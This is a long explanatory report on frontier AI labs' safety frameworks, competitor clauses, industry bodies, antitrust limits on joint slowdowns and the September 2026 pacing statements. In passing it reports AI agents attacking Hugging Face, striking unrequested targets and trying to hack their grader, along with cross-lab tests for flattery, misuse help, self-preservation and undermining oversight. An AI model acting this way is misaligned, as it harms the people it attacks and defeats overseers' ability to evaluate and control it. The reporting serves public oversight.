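In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. In May 2026, it published a second framework to deal with new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

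Google DeepMind says its security measures bring their full benefit only if other AI companies adopt them too, according to a summary by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas. The company could use this to justify weaker security, but the argument is less specific than OpenAI's list of conditions.

In the framework that METR included in its comparison, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical level if it could not make the model safe. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model arguably does not do so if a rival's model would help an attacker just as much. Meta has since published a fuller framework, which also covers loss of control over AI.

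Anthropic's change was the largest. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

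An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still follow something like the second list. If it has, or will soon have, a model able to largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are safe, it will match their safety or delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic to copy, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

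Most competitor clauses set a strict rule and let the company relax it, whereas Anthropic's requires it to stop only when conditions are favourable. The difference is clearest in a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation that worries people most. In that case Anthropic has no duty to delay and says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause, in a sentence it added in April 2026.

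Anthropic attached some conditions. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models already pose a high risk, it must use its next risk report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report, not just the chief executive.

### Do the clauses undo the promise?

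In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust. Anthropic had promised not to go ahead if doing so was dangerous, and it dropped the promise because it expected competition to make keeping it unwise. But competition was predictable, and the promise was valuable because it would hold even when a rival was gaining, since a company doesn't need a promise to be careful when caution has no downside.

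Anthropic replies that the total danger depends on every developer. If one lab pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic would rather have outside bodies judge the safety of all frontier developers by the same standard.

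The two-company example supports part of this reply, since a company bound to be careful does worst against a fast rival. Being free to speed up in response can even discourage the rival from racing. A rival that knows it will be matched can expect 1 from racing instead of 4, so it does better to stay careful and get 3. But this works only if the response is quick and the rival expects it. It also assumes that companies can see each other's safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies.

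When more companies are involved, the same clauses can weaken everyone's safeguards. Suppose the least careful developer's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than its rival. A third company might then treat OpenAI's release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, while under commercial pressure to release.

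The reply is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone detailed help with a biological weapon, a second lab that withholds the same help protects few people. Accidents are different, because each careless lab adds its own chance of one. Suppose every careless lab has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster by losing control of its AI. Two such labs create a 19% risk of at least one disaster, and three create a 27% risk. A lab that stays careful therefore makes the world safer even if no other lab follows its example, unless the other labs become more dangerous without it among the leaders. Anthropic believes its own absence would have this effect, but this forecast about its own importance also suits the company's interests.

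The clauses are hard to reconcile with what the companies signed in Seoul, where they promised to stop if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds, regardless of what others did. Anthropic can answer that it announced and explained its change, as the pledge requires. But that provision allows companies to change how they meet the commitments, and probably does not allow them to drop one.

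### Late reports and the AI Safety Index

Most public disputes over compliance have been about whether a company published its safety results when it released a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made in Washington and Seoul. Google repeated its answer from a week earlier, that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It later published one.

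Google's defence had some basis, because neither pledge sets a date for the report. Yet the public needs the results most when it starts to use a model, and a report published weeks later cannot influence the decision to release it. OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. That July xAI released Grok 4 without a report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and the uses for which they were unsuitable.

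The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest regular attempt to compare the companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey answers gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

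| | Overall grade | Score | December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
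| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which means readiness for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. The experts rated safety frameworks more highly, but complained that they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, for instance, executives can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At xAI, the experts found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which would leave the threshold with no practical effect.

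Seoul signatories hold the top five places in the ranking, but Mistral, which signed in May 2024, came last, behind Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed only the Chinese pledge. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a full safety framework 17 months after the deadline to do so, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish one.

The grades depend heavily on the judgement of seven people, whose individual marks are confidential. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing, and even OpenAI's slip from C+ to C may not mean much. The large gap between the top three and the rest is more believable, and it fits METR's findings on which companies had published a framework.

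The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors do. They advised Anthropic to reverse the February revision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the panel, said the companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the frameworks' wording. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not relax a safeguard if it judges that doing so would meaningfully increase the risk, but no outsider can overrule that judgement.

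## Industry-run bodies and the limits set by antitrust law

Under the safety frameworks, each company judges itself. The companies have also made a few joint arrangements to exchange warnings, test each other's models or plan common standards. These are agreements between competitors, so antitrust law limits how far they can go.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the White House ceremony. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still its only members in June 2026. That month, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it was an "industry-supported" non-profit (Meserole, 2026). It therefore depends on money from the companies it might need to criticise. In 2023, the founders and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety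 research.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or a way to corrupt its training data. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the sharing is voluntary, and the Forum spent about a year working out the scope with its members' experts and lawyers.

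Sharing safety information is probably the easiest kind of cooperation for rivals. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a company gives up little by reporting it. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

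The Forum also publishes guidance. In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: results for the public, results for trusted experts, and results a company should keep private. A second paper, from May 2025, reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a threshold for biological risk. The consensus was fairly loose, since the members' frameworks still defined that threshold quite differently in December.

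In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. Their concern was copying by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business commentary that relays a Bloomberg report. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so detecting distillation has some safety value, but it also protects the three companies' sales. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in a brief on incident reporting that companies need clearer legal protection before they will share more. It also suggested that developers could voluntarily brief government agencies on new capabilities or early test results.

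The Forum has no known power to inspect a member's models, fine a member or delay a launch. It could presumably expel a member, but losing access to the Forum's jailbreak collection would do little to deter a company that stood to gain billions from an early release. The Forum does not appear to have sanctioned any member.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The labs came closest to inspecting each other in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers. Both published their findings on 27 August.

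Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. Overall, it found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

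OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a hard test of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements.

The findings are fairly credible because each company published results that favoured its competitor. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not change a launch date, and neither company could make the other fix anything.

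Anthropic called the exercise a pilot, but the two companies do not seem to have published a second round. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for the main American labs and a few of the top Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. He would have had less reason to propose this if such testing were already routine.

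### The planned standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a permanent body to test advanced models before release. CNN reported the talks on 14 September 2026 and traced them to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hadas Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

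The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance an AI safety organisation* (Li Jia, 2026) adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

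The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September the companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight. The group was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Li reports that it would also spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. This could be its most useful job, since many of those commitments are too vague to check.

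The working group was still discussing whether the new body should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already runs some. Some members thought the center lacked the resources to keep up. The group had considered well-known people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them. Stan found no account of what enforcement powers the body would have.

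Its membership was also unclear. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would make it harder for such developers to compete. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

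The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, which was still within that schedule, so the plan had not yet produced anything that could bind a lab.

Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". One of those tools is a duty to fix the problems the tests find. An industry body can publish a failed result with little legal risk, but it takes a larger risk when its members agree that none of them will sell a model that failed.

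### What antitrust law allows

The table shows how American and European law would probably treat four kinds of agreement. No court has yet ruled on an AI safety agreement of any of these kinds.

| Agreement between labs | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks, threats and safety findings | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Write a common test that each lab may use or ignore | Usually lawful | Usually lawful if the process is open and transparent |
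| Release no model that fails the test | Uncertain | Uncertain, and may need an exemption |
| Delay all new models, or cap their capabilities | Probably illegal, even if the aim is safety | Probably illegal unless it meets strict conditions |

In the United States, the main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies may not defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a product better, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have done the same.

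Sharing safety information falls under the rule of reason. A warning about a jailbreak does little to reduce competition, but companies could use the same channel to share launch dates, prices or details of the next model, which would help them coordinate. The Forum's agreement covers new capabilities, which its lawyers need to watch most closely because a lab that tells another its unreleased model can now automate a cyberattack is giving a useful warning but also revealing how far ahead it is.

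A common test is also usually lawful, and can even help competition by letting customers compare products. It is legally riskier when companies use the test to shut another company out. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a gas industry association that had refused it a seal of approval. The association's members included utilities that would not supply gas for burners without the seal. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft tried to enforce a safety standard by agreeing to refuse computing power to any lab that failed the industry's test, the lab could bring a similar claim. Later rulings gave companies more room to defend such refusals, but less room when they jointly control something that a competitor needs.

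An agreement to delay products is much harder to defend because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true, because a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

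Labs that agreed to slow down would be making nearly the same argument, that competition leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a short delay was a necessary part of a joint testing programme that improved their products. This might work for two months of tests on a particular model, but probably not for a general limit on the speed of progress.

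European law starts from a similar rule. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". It exempts an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restriction and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies therefore have somewhat more room than under American law to argue that an agreement benefits the public, but they would struggle to show that a slowdown covering every leading lab met the last condition.

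A case against German carmakers shows how the European Commission separates lawful cooperation from illegal restraint. In 2021 it found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but spared Daimler, which had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted some of their other cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid and discussing the fluid's quality. AI labs would say that their case is different because they would be restraining something dangerous rather than something that benefited the public. Still, the case shows that an agreement on how far to develop a technology can be illegal even if nobody discusses prices.

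In the clearest antitrust cases, American prosecutors can seek prison sentences for executives. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose an illegal delay deprived 10 million subscribers of a better model for two months, and a court valued the improvement at $10 a month for each subscriber. Their loss would be $200 million, and the companies would owe $600 million. In Europe, a fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

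Antitrust law also weakens any penalty the labs might set for themselves. Two labs could sign a contract requiring either one to pay the other $5 billion if it launched early. In the earlier two-company game, such a penalty makes care the better choice. But a court will not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so a lab that launched early could refuse to pay.

### A lawsuit over the September statements

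After several chief executives said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, private plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow it. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs will need to prove that an agreement existed. Companies may independently decide to slow down, even for the same reason and at the same time, and a chief executive may say in public that the industry is moving too fast. The case may therefore fail, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing timetables with each other. Without such discussions, an agreement is hard to reach.

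### Ways to get legal protection

The quickest official route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted these letters on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). A letter does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. No request from an AI lab seems to have become public.

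General guidance would help too, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the main document, their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in December 2024. They said its methods were outdated and it did not deal with technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

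Several think tanks used the inquiry to ask for clearer rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) requested guidance specifically on AI safety and security, and the Mercatus Center asked for it to cover safety testing and common standards. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting general collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and research collaborations with up to 25%. These protections might help smaller developers, but the leading labs, whose agreement would matter most, would probably exceed both limits together.

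Congress has already given standards development some antitrust protection. A 1993 law, extended in 2004, requires courts to judge a qualifying standards organisation's work under the rule of reason. If the organisation notifies the government, it also faces only single damages instead of triple. To qualify, it must be open, balance different interests, and have fair procedures and a way to appeal. A body that three labs designed for themselves would therefore have to include other interests first. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part in it. The same law protects joint research ventures, but generally not agreements that restrict what else their members may research, so labs could not use it to protect an agreement to slow each other down.

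A new exemption would go further. An article in Lawfare suggests adapting the protection that Congress gave companies for sharing information about cyber threats. This would suit the Forum's work but would not cover a delay. A closer precedent is the antitrust immunity that the Department of Transportation can grant to international airline alliances that coordinate schedules and share revenue, as the Justice Department's Kallay (2025) explained in a speech. The Department of Transportation must first find that the alliance serves the public interest, and it also considers the effect on competition. Under a similar law for AI, labs could propose a slowdown and an agency would decide whether the safety benefit justified it.

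### Did anyone obtain an exemption?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a joint slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, as Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No such exemption appears to have become law.

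The administration was hostile to the request and described it as digging a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors, according to the Law360 headline. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. In April, Omeed Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had been milder, saying he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

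### A real obstacle or an excuse?

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this view some support when he said that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing AI safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

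Most of those experts opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. They disagreed about how much current law allows. Some believed the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. One doubted, because of the engineers' case, that agencies or courts may weigh safety against harm to competition at all. If specialists disagree, a careful company lawyer could reasonably advise against signing.

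Antitrust law is weakest as an excuse for not testing models or sharing information, because the labs have already done both. It also does not stop a company from hiring outside evaluators, publishing its results on time or deciding on its own to hold back a dangerous model, so a lab that blames the law for failing to do these things is not being candid.

Antitrust law probably forbids labs from agreeing to a joint delay. Each lab may lawfully slow down alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would lose ground to rivals that did not. A joint delay would protect a careful company from that loss.

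The labs' complaint about antitrust law would be more convincing if they submitted a narrow draft agreement for a business review letter. The agreement might commit each lab to withhold any model that failed a named test until the lab had fixed the problem, and rule out discussion of prices or general launch dates. A refusal would be good evidence that antitrust law is an obstacle. If the request were approved, the labs would lose part of their excuse for not agreeing. The labs could also lobby together for a law that imposes the same delay on all of them, which American antitrust law generally allows without an exemption.

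## The September 2026 calls to slow development

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival AI companies publicly backed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. This is usually called pacing, which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work can keep up.

The idea already had support inside the labs. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down if necessary, and wrote that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone.

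That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned a few days before 12 September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI had just postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

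### Four statements in nine hours

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the calls to slow development with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of about 3,800 words. The times in the table come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Embedded evaluators are outside safety testers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

| Eastern time | Who | What he said | What he promised |
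|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| About 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | Nothing |

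Berkowitz writes that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, which is only loosely true. Musk and Hassabis agreed with an essay. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman went further and promised to admit evaluators, but he gave no date and did not say how much OpenAI would slow down. Berkowitz's account includes no endorsement from Meta, another major lab, or from Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three big cloud companies.

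The same day, Altman announced a more expensive decision, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told *Fortune* that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He gave that interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay came out, so the decision was not a response to it.

### What the essay proposes

When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense and questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks there is plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

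He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, which might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked every lab to behave as if the incident had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents.

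Outsiders could judge the second reason better than the first. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had investigated the attack and published its findings, whereas in September the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came mostly from the labs.

The essay then sets out three steps:

1. Each lab gives embedded evaluators lasting access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
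2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This needs the rivals' consent and, because of antitrust law, some help from governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Only governments can do this.

The only step that bound Anthropic immediately was therefore a promise to let others monitor it, which a lab can keep without slowing down. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in September he named no delay that Anthropic would accept.

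It still makes sense to begin with evaluators. In the two-company example, a penalty for moving too fast works only if someone is likely to notice the breach, and a company has little reason to believe its rival has slowed down if nobody can check. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

### How embedded evaluators work

Most outside evaluators receive a model and test it, whereas embedded evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to the staff. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and find problems the company has missed. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors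 sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had started work and that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, was also an evaluator. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

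Anthropic admits that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), Anthropic itself pays its evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a commercial reason, apart from the fee, to stay on good terms with a leading lab.

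METR published two sets of findings on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR was therefore able to publicly question the company's reading of its own safety policy.

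The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much Anthropic still controls what METR can publish. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions affected them.

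Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's strength take more risks. An evaluator who sees everything and publishes only conclusions could let rivals check each other's conduct without learning each other's secrets. But Anthropic decides what to remove, which is a weakness. If a neutral body decided instead, readers would have less reason to wonder whether a redaction protected the public or the company.

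### The dare to slow down alone

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, replied that Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by the labs to shape the rules to their own advantage.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, reports Anthropic's earlier answer to this kind of challenge: a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. The two-company example supports this answer. A sincere lab and a cynical one might both refuse to stop alone, so Sacks could not tell from a refusal which kind he was dealing with.

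A lab can do a lot without stopping development. It can delay one model, move researchers to safety work, or keep its newest system out of its own research for a while without breaking antitrust law. Altman conceded as much when he said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation.

Sacks had some grounds for suspicion because of the timing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But a chief executive can fear both the dangers of AI and action by Congress, so the companies' later concessions are better evidence than guesses about their motives.

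### Why should a chief executive set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they constrain it. He adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic sold shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, while OpenAI held off.

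Karpf also rejects the comparison with banks. Bank supervision is required by law and enforced with large fines, but evaluators who enter by invitation have neither advantage. He also asks who will pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills works alongside its staff for $80,000, he expects the evaluator eventually to apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron while approving its accounts.

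Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". That seems to describe METR's powers accurately. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, and has, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model or continue giving it access.

Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed legislation based on five principles. Karpf is more persuasive about the period before any such law exists, when a company chooses its own evaluators, pays some of them and edits what they publish.

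### The lead over China

Supporters of fast development most often object that Chinese companies will catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", and that a longer slowdown would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

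He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay that set American labs back the full six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. The extra year or two that he hopes to gain for safety research would use up all of it. By his own figures, the democracies could not get the time he wants unless China also slowed down or was held back.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports keeping export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A delay might protect the American lead if a lab uses the time to improve security,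 because a thief who copies an American model's weights closes much of the gap at once.

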